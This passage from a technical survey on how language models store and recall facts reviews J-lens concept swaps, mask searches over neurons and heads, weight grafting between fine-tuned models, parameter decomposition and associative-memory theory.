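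The average effect may differ from the effect on a particular prompt. The approximation is also meant for small changes, but the readout multiplies the entire vector by $J_\ell$. A high score for "Paris" is therefore a prediction about what an intervention would do, and it still has to be tested by intervening.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets, but its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions, which require connecting two facts. On these questions, however, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Since the logit lens recovers many of the same words, the main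 advantage of the J-lens for factual recall may be that it finds directions the model uses.

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails to read those layers or whether they contain nothing the model could put into words. Patching and knockout experiments place much of the processing of the subject in early layers, so the lens works worst in the layers where it would be most useful for checking those experiments.

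### Swapping the unstated step

The main causal test exchanges two concepts inside the vector. Let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the J-lens directions for two tokens, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two columns. The researchers compute the vector's coordinates along both directions, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and then set

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. If $h$ has a coordinate of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", $h'$ has 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same.

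This swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". On 50 two-hop questions, replacing the unstated intermediate with a random one of the same kind made the answer matching the replacement the top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would bypass the second step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers, as expected if the model uses the intermediate to work out the answer.

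They also built a vector for each intermediate without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this vector into a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions, which the lens can read, and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from changing the concept's J-lens coordinates in later layers.

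In an experiment closer to the recall of a single fact, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about a country's capital, main language and continent, among others. The answer changed to match the new country in 42 of 48 trials. Months and animals were harder to swap, and swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's direction was already weak.

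One swap changes several facts at once, so the "France" direction seems to identify the subject. Later layers still have to supply "Beijing" or "Chinese" after the swap, much as they do when researchers activate one of Yona and colleagues' entity cells. The experiment therefore locates an input to factual recall, but not where the model stores the link between China and Beijing.

The lens also lacks many subjects, because it has directions only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for longer names from passages that lead up to those names. Replacing the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

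A successful swap does not mean that the model needs these directions for every fact. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for the model's likely next tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. The heaviest version of the removal reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, fell below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. They suggest that one-step recall can bypass the concepts the lens reads, but the TriviaQA result shows that this depends on the form of the question.

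### Lenses on open-weight models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat these swaps on the same models. But Gurnee and colleagues published their code, and Neuronpedia hosts J-lenses for several open-weight models.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested the readings on four of them, fixing the layers and hypotheses before the test runs. They used two-hop statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", where the intermediate entity, Spain, never appears in the text. The model first answered alone. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou measured how often the J-lens ranked the intermediate entity among its top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. The table gives the results for cases where the model switched to the wrong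 answer.

| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden | Injecting the intermediate restored the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.37 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.25 | No |

When their earlier answer was hidden (second column), all four models still represented the intermediate to some degree, so they could derive it from the question. They did not need to see "Madrid" and work backwards to "Spain".

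The evidence that the J-lens reads more than the logit lens is mixed. With the earlier answer visible, the logit lens scored at most 0.06 in the first three models. But when Gemma answered without seeing an earlier answer, the two lenses scored 0.82 and 0.78. Even after Gemma had adopted the earlier answer, the logit lens ranked the intermediate above the unrelated entity slightly more clearly than the J-lens did, ignoring the cutoff of 100. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had already done better on a separate set of facts, so the comparison favours the J-lens.

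The interventions carried over less well than the readings. Adding the intermediate's J-lens direction restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma or Llama. Gemma's intermediate was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, so readability alone doesn't explain the difference. These injections are a partial test of the Claude results, because they were exploratory and added one direction, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' swaps exchanged two.

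Steering has worked in more model families, though in a different experiment. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues pushed the vectors in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B along the J-lens direction for the token that most often ranked first in those layers. They increased the push, in either direction, until the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities, Llama's correct answers changed at an average push of 12.7% of the vector's length and its wrong answers at 4.3%. Correct answers were also harder to change in the other two models. The directions clearly influence answers, but in layers this late they may affect readout rather than recall.

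Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, a refinement that Ayonrinde and Lindsey fitted to show known intermediate steps on labelled tasks. This fitting improves the lens's readouts but may complicate future comparisons, because a lens trained to show intermediate steps gives weaker evidence that a model represents them than one computed from the model's derivatives alone.

### Correct answers that appear only at the end

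Many facts seem to be located at the very end of the model, if location means where researchers can decode them. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) tested models from five families (Pythia, Gemma, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral), with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Between 26.8% and 93.4% of correct answers did not enter the top ten predictions at any intermediate layer. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and argues that factual knowledge appears abruptly in the final layers. On average, answers that a model could compute appeared at layer 22.1 of 28, and memorised facts at layer 28.0.

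Gao also used a tuned lens and concluded that the pattern was not an artefact of the readout. In a sentiment-classification control, 0.5% of correct answers in Qwen and 2.0% in Mistral never reached the top ten before the end, compared with 85.9% and 26.8% for facts. The control supports a difference between the tasks. However, sentiment labels are a small set of common words, while a factual answer must outrank many similar names, and that alone could make it slower to reach the top ten.

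The result is good evidence that the answer word often becomes prominent late, but weaker evidence that recall happens late. A vector can contain "Paris" along with so much other information that the word ranks 50th, and a cutoff of ten would miss it. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top ten as well, but raised the cutoff to 100 because no layer of Qwen3.5-4B passed their readability test at ten. The model may also have recalled the fact in another form or at another position. In Geva and colleagues' study, the answers that attention extracted ranked on average far below the top ten in the subject's vector, so someone using a cutoff of ten would conclude that the fact was absent just before the model extracted it.

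The results also vary between models. In Mistral, nearly three-quarters of the correct answers reached the top ten before the last layer. Correct answers often appear late, but this is far from a general rule about how transformers recall facts.

### Decodable but unused

A model can contain information that it does not use for the task at hand. This is an old problem for probes, classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations but did not establish what the models did with it. The logit lens, the tuned lens and direct logit attribution have the same limitation because they leave the model's run unchanged. J-lens readouts do too, unless researchers follow them with a swap or an ablation.

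Gurnee and colleagues found that a word readable in the J-lens can affect some of a model's outputs but not others. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish with different tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates for all of them. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer when they asked what language the passage was in. When they asked for a famous writer in that language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

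A lens can also miss information that the model uses. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width while no number appears in the J-lens, and swapping the number directions does not move the line break, so the model must be using some representation of the line's length that the lens doesn't show. Failing to decode a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model has not recalled it, which is another reason for caution about late crystallization.

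In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared a probe with lens directions in Minerva-7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on Italian and English. They put falsehoods in questions about 25 facts. When the question only presupposed the falsehood, the model answered as if the falsehood were true for 18 of the facts. They then took 25 cases, across several wordings of the falsehood, in which the model gave the false answer although the true one was still readable from its internal state. Removing the J-lens direction for the false answer restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, restored it in none.

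Davide and Collovà's probe distinguished true from false statements with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction restored none of the answers. They conclude that decodable information need not control what a model writes. That is reasonable, but this comparison is not a fair test of it. The probe's direction separates truth from falsehood in general, while the lens direction corresponds to the specific wrong answer that was blocking the right one. Even if the model relied on the probe's direction, there is little reason to expect that removing it would restore the right answer. The probe also came from a much earlier layer than the lens directions, which they removed in layers 19 to 29. In those later layers, removing directions taken directly from the output matrix could also restore answers, so the result does not depend on the Jacobian.

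## Locating facts in the weights

Patching, steering and lenses all work on activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. The weights stay the same across prompts, so a fact the model can recall at any time has to be in them. One argument for intervening on the weights directly is therefore that activations can show where information about a fact passes during a run, but only a change to the weights can show where the fact is stored.

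*Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), another version of the weight-swapping study introduced earlier, gives a more technical reason. Replacing a residual stream vector also replaces everything that earlier layers added to it. Patching the output of a single MLP is narrower, but the MLP computed that output from its input in the other run, so the patch can still carry information from that run's earlier layers.

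Researchers can also replace only part of a vector, by choosing some directions and swapping what lies along them:

$$h' = h^A - P h^A + P h^B.$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are vectors from two runs, and $P$ projects a vector onto the chosen directions. The swap leaves the rest of $h^A$ unchanged. But earlier layers may have written along the same directions, so the swap still doesn't isolate one layer's contribution.

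Some interventions on activations are also interventions on weights. For example, setting a neuron's activation to zero at every token has the same effect as deleting its outgoing weights. Weights can also move information without storing it. If an attention head copies "Paris" from "France" to "is", deleting the head's weights destroys the answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. A researcher who wants to find where a fact is stored therefore has to rule out weights that only move the answer.

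### Learning which components to delete

One approach is to use an optimiser to search for the components a model uses to recall a fact. In 2024, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks over a model's parameters to find what they called knowledge-critical subnetworks. Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method to look for the MLP neurons and attention heads used to recall one fact in one question format, such as France's capital in an open question.

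A mask has one entry for each neuron and head, 1 to keep it and 0 to delete it. There are far too many combinations to try one by one, so each entry starts as a continuous number that training can adjust by gradient descent. The number becomes 0 or 1 whenever the model runs. Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}.$$

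Let $p(f,t)$ be the model's normal probability for the first token of the right answer to fact $f$ in format $t$. Let $p_-(f,t)$ be that probability after deleting the selected components. For $p_+(f,t)$, the researchers replace the subject with a meaningless placeholder and paste in the selected components' activations from the original prompt. The terms for necessity and sufficiency are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_-(f,t) - \tau\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \big(p_+(f,t) - p(f,t)\big)^2,$$

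where $\tau$ is the chance level: 0 when the model writes the answer itself, 0.25 for multiple choice with four options, and 0.5 when there are two options. In formats with options, an extra term pushes the total probability of the wrong options up to $1-\tau$. Without it, a mask could succeed by ruining the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

The term for specificity penalises side effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats:

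$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \operatorname{mean}_{f' \ne f}\big(p_-(f',t) - p(f',t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \ne t}\big(p_-(f,t') - p(f,t')\big)^2 + \dots$$

The omitted terms do the same for the placeholder test, so that pasting in the activations for France does not restore the capital of Italy. Finally, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$ is the share of all heads selected plus the share of all neurons selected, and minimizing it keeps the set small.

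If a mask lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1 in open questions, the necessity term is 0.01. If the same mask lowers the probability of every other capital from 0.9 to 0.7, the specificity term is 0.04, so this side effect adds four times as much to the loss as the remaining probability of "Paris". Optimisation will therefore often produce a mask that has a weaker effect on the target but does less damage elsewhere.

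The search takes a lot of compute. Training the masks for one fact took about ten hours on one GPU, which could handle two facts at once. Elhelo and colleagues estimate a total of about 2,200 GPU hours for 437 facts in three models. They trained each mask on five wordings of the question and tested it on two others. They also set aside a quarter of the other facts to test for side effects.

### What the masks found

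For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, deletion caused drops of 29% to 89% on the target and changes of at most 8% for other formats and other facts. These results come from 22 facts that the model answered reliably in every format.

For sufficiency, the researchers measured how much of the accuracy lost to the placeholder came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{acc}_{\text{placeholder}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{placeholder}}}.$$

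If accuracy is 0.9 on the original prompt, 0.1 with the placeholder and 0.7 after the patch, recovery is 75%. For the official-language facts, recovery ranged from 69% to 102%. At 102%, the patched model did slightly better than on the original prompt.

High recovery is only limited evidence that the selected neurons store the fact, because this test is itself activation patching. The pasted activations come from the run on the original prompt, so they include whatever the model had already computed from the name "France". The selected neurons may store the fact, or they may have received it from components outside the mask. Only the deletion test changes the weights, and the specificity checks help rule out components that move many facts without storing them. For example, a head that carries every country's language to the last position would fail these checks, because deleting it would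 also damage recall for other countries.

The result also holds in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. With masks for 21 facts in each of two datasets, the model lost 10% to 93% of its accuracy on the targeted facts, while other results changed by at most 2%. At the low end of that range, some masks barely affected the fact they were meant to remove.

### One fact, several question formats

Elhelo and colleagues mainly studied whether a model looks up a fact in the same place however the question is asked. They compared open questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice, multiple choice that asks for the wrong option, and true-or-false statements. Some datasets also had questions that required a second fact. For each fact, they found a separate set of components for each format.

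At first they kept the sets separate by excluding components that earlier masks had selected. When they dropped this requirement, the sets still hardly overlapped. The average overlap between neurons for the same fact in two formats was 0.05, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. At that level, two sets of 100 neurons would share about ten. Random sets from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, so there was a small common core.

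The researchers argue that this rules out a single store with a separate readout for each format. If the model worked that way, deleting a format's readout would damage every fact in that format, and deleting the store would damage the fact in every format. Neither happened, so the components they found must depend on both the fact and the format.

Some of these components may still belong to readout. The model answers a multiple-choice question with an option number and a true-or-false question with "True" or "False", so a neuron that pushes the output towards "Paris" would matter for the open question but not for these. It would not affect other capitals either, so it would pass every specificity check without storing the link to France. Elhelo and colleagues reply that any readout component specific to both a fact and a format already encodes which fact it serves. That is enough for their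 claim that formats rely on different parameters, but the distinction between storage and readout still matters to anyone trying to find where the fact is.

Readout of the answer word can't be the whole explanation, though, because open questions and sentences with a blank both require the model to write the answer, yet they had separate components in OLMo-2-7B. The separation was less complete in Gemma-2-27B, where pasting in the components for sentences with a blank recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

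The specificity term also rewards the optimiser for avoiding anything that several formats share. If a model had one central store for a fact and some smaller parts for each format, deleting the store would harm the other formats, so the search would avoid deleting it. Testing on new wordings shows that a mask is not tailored to particular prompts, but neither this nor dropping the rule against overlap removes the bias. The masks show that a model has parts specific to a fact and a format, and that losing them can be very damaging, but they don't rule out a shared store.

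The separation was also weaker for formats in which the model judges given options than for formats in which it writes the answer. Elhelo and colleagues scored separation by averaging three quantities: the share of target accuracy that survived deletion, the relative change for other facts, and the relative change for other formats. A perfectly separable set scores 0. Across three models and five datasets, the average score was 0.21 for judging formats and 0.11 for writing formats.

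### When a model learns a fact in each format

Training checkpoints provide evidence that does not depend on the mask search. If there is a single store, a model that can already answer one kind of question about France's capital should be able to answer the other kinds too, as soon as it has learned how those kinds of question work. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably answers fact $f$ in format $t$. Let $E(f,\bar t)$ be the first at which it answers that fact in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it answers at least 25% of all facts in format $t$. A single store predicts that

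$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

A test of this on 230 facts in six formats gave 1,031 usable combinations in OLMo-3-7B. The prediction failed for 47.9% of them, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. With other thresholds for a reliable answer, the failure rate was between 49% and 51% in the smaller model and between 33% and 45% in the larger one.

These failures may have a simpler cause than separate stores. A model that answers a quarter of the facts in a format may still be learning the format. Facts can also be stored more or less strongly, and a weakly stored fact may be enough for the model to pick Paris from four options but not to write it unprompted. The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that the model first answered in plain sentence completion carried over to other formats 62% to 94% of the time. For facts it first answered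 in either kind of multiple choice, the rate was 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false questions, which the model learned late in training. Elhelo and colleagues themselves suggest that choosing between options requires less knowledge of a fact.

They also ran a statistical test that allows for some facts and some formats being harder than others. It splits the log-probability of the right answer, for each wording of a question, into a sum:

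$$\log P = m + a_{\text{fact}} + b_{\text{format}} + c_{\text{fact, format}} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a$ is how well the model knows the fact, $b$ is how easy the format is, and the noise is variation between wordings. If knowing a fact helped equally in every format, the combined term $c$ would be zero. At the end of training, $c$ accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact and 3% for the format. This result is harder to explain by difficulty alone, but a single store could still produce it if probability rises with knowledge along a different curve in each format.

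For facts about which country a landmark is in, deleting the components for a format made Gemma-2-9B lose 20% to 72% of its accuracy in that format when it answered directly, but only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Deleting the most damaging components from a different format caused larger losses after reasoning (11% to 31%) than for direct answers (at most 8%). A model that reasons in writing can state the fact as an ordinary sentence and then use that sentence to pick an option, which would explain why it relies on components from more than one format.

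### Swapping weights token by token

Deleting weights can test necessity, but testing sufficiency with the masks required activation patching. Dynamic weight grafting uses weights to test sufficiency too. It requires two copies of a model, one from before it learned a set of facts and one from after, and runs the earlier copy with selected weights from the later one.

Earlier researchers had grafted weights for a whole run. Nief and colleagues let the choice depend on the token. For component $c$, such as one MLP matrix, the weights at token $t$ are

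$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0,\\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1. \end{cases}$$

The procedure has four steps for each token:

1. Choose which components should use fine-tuned weights at this token, and swap them in.
2. Run the model on the token, with access to the saved attention keys and values from earlier tokens.
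3. Save the new keys and values, so that later tokens can read them.
4. Restore the original weights.

Grafting avoids the objection to patching because it does not overwrite the residual stream with activations from another run. A grafted MLP takes its input from the current run and adds to the residual stream what the fine-tuned MLP would add given that input.

The facts were about pairs of actors who appeared together in invented films. The researchers generated 1,000 film records and wrote each one in ten ways, as short articles or questions and answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-1.1-2B and Llama-3.2-1B on these texts. The test prompts looked like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the first token of the second actor's name was among the model's top five. They chose this loose criterion partly because grafted models often ranked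 common words such as "the" highly.

Grafting at both the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the fine-tuned accuracy. Nief and colleagues link each position to a pathway. In the enrichment pathway, the model adds the new fact to the vector at the actor's name, as in Geva and colleagues' three-stage account. In the recall pathway, it retrieves the fact at the last token, just before answering. This use of "recall" is narrower than usual, since enrichment also brings the fact into the activations.

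Grafting the fine-tuned weights at the last token alone gave 53% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. The original weights, which had not been trained on the film, processed the actor's name, so the name's vector could identify Brad Pitt but could not contain the new co-star. In GPT-2 XL, grafting at the actor's name alone gave 28%. The grafts at the name included the fine-tuned embeddings, so part of that effect could come from the embeddings rather than the layers.

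Nief and colleagues tested whether the two positions were necessary by grafting everywhere else, which left accuracy near zero. Accuracy was nearly as low when they left out only the last token, except in GPT-2 XL, where it was much higher. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, grafting everywhere except the actor's name also worked far better than grafting only the last token. Other positions must therefore contribute something in these two models, but they did not investigate what.

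The last word of the test prompt, "with", is part of the phrase that expresses the relation, so the model might have retrieved the fact because of that word and not because it was about to answer. The researchers repeated the test with a question followed by "An actor named", where the last word is not part of that phrase, and the results were similar.

### Which matrices changed

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so position grafting alone cannot show which weights store a fact. Grafting all the layers at the last token shows only when the weights supply the fact. Nief and colleagues had to graft individual components to find which weights store it.

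The researchers also had to separate the facts from the general skill of completing sentences about co-stars. They used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on sentences in both directions and another on sentences in only one. Both models learned this kind of sentence, but only the first learned the direction being tested. Moving weights from the first model to the second at the last token should therefore transfer the facts without having to transfer the skill.

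In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. The attention output matrix converts the information gathered by the heads into an update to the residual stream. Leaving out these matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of the attention mechanism, which determines which positions the heads attend to and what information they take from them, made little difference. The MLP's incoming and outgoing matrices each recovered some accuracy when combined with the attention output matrix, but good performance required both MLP matrices.

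A stricter experiment combined parts of three models. The original model had not been trained on any of the films, the second had been trained on sentences of the same kind about other actors, and the third had been trained on the test facts. The third supplied only the attention output matrices and MLPs in the upper half of the layers, and only at the last token. The second supplied the rest of the attention mechanism there, and attention at the first actor's name. Accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The test facts could only have come from the third model's upper-layer matrices, so this is some of the most direct evidence that particular weights can hold a fact.

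Geva and colleagues had found that blocking attention harmed extraction more than removing MLPs did. Nief and colleagues say the results differ because grafting doesn't delete computations. The experiments also measure different things, since blocking attention shows what the model needs in order to answer, while grafting shows which weights had to change for it to learn something new. A component that already worked well before fine-tuning would not appear in the grafting results, even if recall depended heavily on it.

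This is also why the method is hard to extend to facts such as France's capital. No copy of Llama exists that differs only in never having learned that fact, and an early checkpoint would differ in many other ways. When the researchers trained on the film facts with a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text, the pattern remained but each pathway was weaker on its own. Single pathways were also weaker when only the model's top prediction counted. The low scores are hard to interpret because mixing weights from two models can make the output uncertain even if the fact is present.

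The results do not seem to depend on whether the model already knew the people and films. They were similar for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts, where the new facts contradicted the old ones.

### Splitting weight matrices into simpler parts

Masks and grafts select from units that the architecture provides: neurons, heads and matrices. If a fact shares its neurons with unrelated functions, no selection of whole neurons will isolate it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to learn better units from the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices:

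$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output, so it detects the direction $v_c$ and writes in the direction $u_c$. An MLP down-projection can be written as the same kind of sum, where each $v_c$ picks out a single neuron and each $u_c$ is that neuron's outgoing vector. Parameter decomposition allows any directions and can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The last term, $\Delta$, is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture, and training keeps it small.

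Many sets of rank-one matrices add up to the same $W$, so the method needs a way to choose between them. The aim is that the model should need as few subcomponents as possible at any one token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then tests these estimates by running the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1], \quad m_\Delta \in [0,1].$$

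A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ has to stay, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be fully or partly removed. The model's output should remain close to the original for every permitted choice of the $m$ values, not only when all the unimportant subcomponents are fully removed together.

The stricter requirement matters because the effects of subcomponents can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary ablation would make both look unimportant. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so this test shows that both are important. The researchers can't try every combination, so they use random ones as well as adversarial ones, where they use gradient ascent to look for the values of $m$ that do the most damage.

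Training also penalises the total importance of the subcomponents, with an extra penalty for those that matter at many tokens. This extra penalty makes a subcomponent less likely to combine two unrelated functions. Together, the conditions resemble the tests for a fact. Subcomponents with high importance at a given token should be necessary there and sufficient even when others are missing, and the frequency penalty pushes them towards being specific.

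The result is still a learned decomposition and has some of the drawbacks of sparse autoencoders. It needs its own training, and $\Delta$ plays a similar part to an autoencoder's error term. But the pieces, including $\Delta$, add up exactly to the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead build a separate function that imitates activations, and their features needn't correspond to anything in the weights.

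### A 67-million-parameter test

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 mattered at each token. The table gives the model's prediction loss when different subcomponents remain, and the share of total training compute at which the original model had the same loss.

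| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents removed at random, in part | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Although the differences in loss look small, the last column shows that keeping only the supposedly important subcomponents gives a model no better than the original was after about a tenth of its training. If models learn rare facts late, those facts could easily be part of what is missing.

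The decomposition also withstands only a limited adversarial search for harmful combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents to remove. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but the increase shows that removing some combinations of these subcomponents severely disrupts the model's output.

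They compared parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, counted in any of three ways, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than the transcoders did. But they had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce activations layer by layer. When they trained and evaluated both methods on the same range of objectives, the general advantage disappeared. The decomposition still did reasonably well on objectives it had not been trained on, whereas the transcoders tended to overfit to their own.

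Many subcomponents in attention layers had a clear function but were spread over several heads. Masks over whole heads would miss such a function or remove much else along with it. Elhelo and colleagues' masks selected no heads in Gemma-2-9B. Attention may contribute little that is specific to one fact, or whole heads may be too large a unit to reveal that contribution.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits for two behaviours, choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing brackets. They also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts words about emotions. None of these is recall of a fact triple. Facts may be a harder case because each one matters so rarely. The researchers counted a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million, so they would not count one that was essential for a single fact but needed at fewer than one token in a million.

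Even after a successful decomposition of factual recall, researchers would still have to distinguish the subcomponents that store a fact from those that transport it. For "The capital of France is", the method should mark every subcomponent that the answer depends on, including those that recognise the name and those that move information to the last token. A subcomponent that mattered for France's capital and for no other fact would be a good candidate for storage. Researchers could then delete it from the weights and check whether the model still gave the correct capital of Italy.

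## The case that a fact has no single place

A particular fact may have no weights of its own for masks, grafts and parameter decomposition to find. A model could store thousands of facts on top of one another in the same matrices, and it could have several ways of recalling each one.

### Many facts in one matrix

The simplest model of overlapping storage is a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Each fact has a key $k_i$, which represents the subject, and a value $v_i$, which represents the answer. The matrix is the sum

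$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a whole matrix made by multiplying every coordinate of the value by every coordinate of the key. Adding the terms mixes the facts, because a single entry of $W$ can contain a contribution from every one of them. To look up the first fact, we multiply $W$ by its key:

$$W k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\,v_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} (k_i \cdot k_1)\, v_i.$$

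If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly $v_1$. The rest is interference from facts whose keys overlap with the first.

Suppose France has the key (1, 0) and Italy has the key (0.6, 0.8). Let the value (1, 0) stand for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

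Multiplying by France's key gives (1, 0.6), a score of 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome. Italy's key gives (0.6, 1). Both lookups succeed if the model outputs the higher-scoring answer.

If $W$ is an MLP's down-projection, each coordinate of a key is one neuron's activation. Zeroing the first neuron erases Paris but also lowers Rome's score for Italy from 1 to 0.64. An ablation would show that this neuron is necessary for France's capital, even though it also holds part of Italy's. Geva and colleagues found that a typical passage activates hundreds of neurons in a layer, so in a real model each neuron could hold a small part of many facts.

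Interference can also add up. Suppose the Italian region of Lazio, whose capital is also Rome, has the key (0.6, −0.8). Asking about France would now give Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 1.2, so the lookup would fail. Random keys with many coordinates rarely overlap this much. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a matrix with $d$ rows and columns can store nearly $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors, if the keys and values are random and no two facts share an answer. If the keys were at right angles to one another, the limit would be only $d$. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is $d = 4{,}096$, $d^2$ is about 16.8 million, though the logarithmic factors reduce that limit. A matrix that stores many more facts than it has columns can't give each fact its own neuron.

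Theory doesn't determine which kind of layer holds the facts either. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that has to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They prove that it can answer perfectly if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show how a trained language model divides the facts between attention and MLP layers.

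### MLPs built to store facts

Earlier studies found that trained language models store facts at close to the best possible rate per parameter, which is hard to explain if each fact has its own neuron. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, but choosing one answer out of a million takes only 20 bits. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examine how an MLP could use its weights more efficiently by calculating, without training, weights that store a given set of facts.

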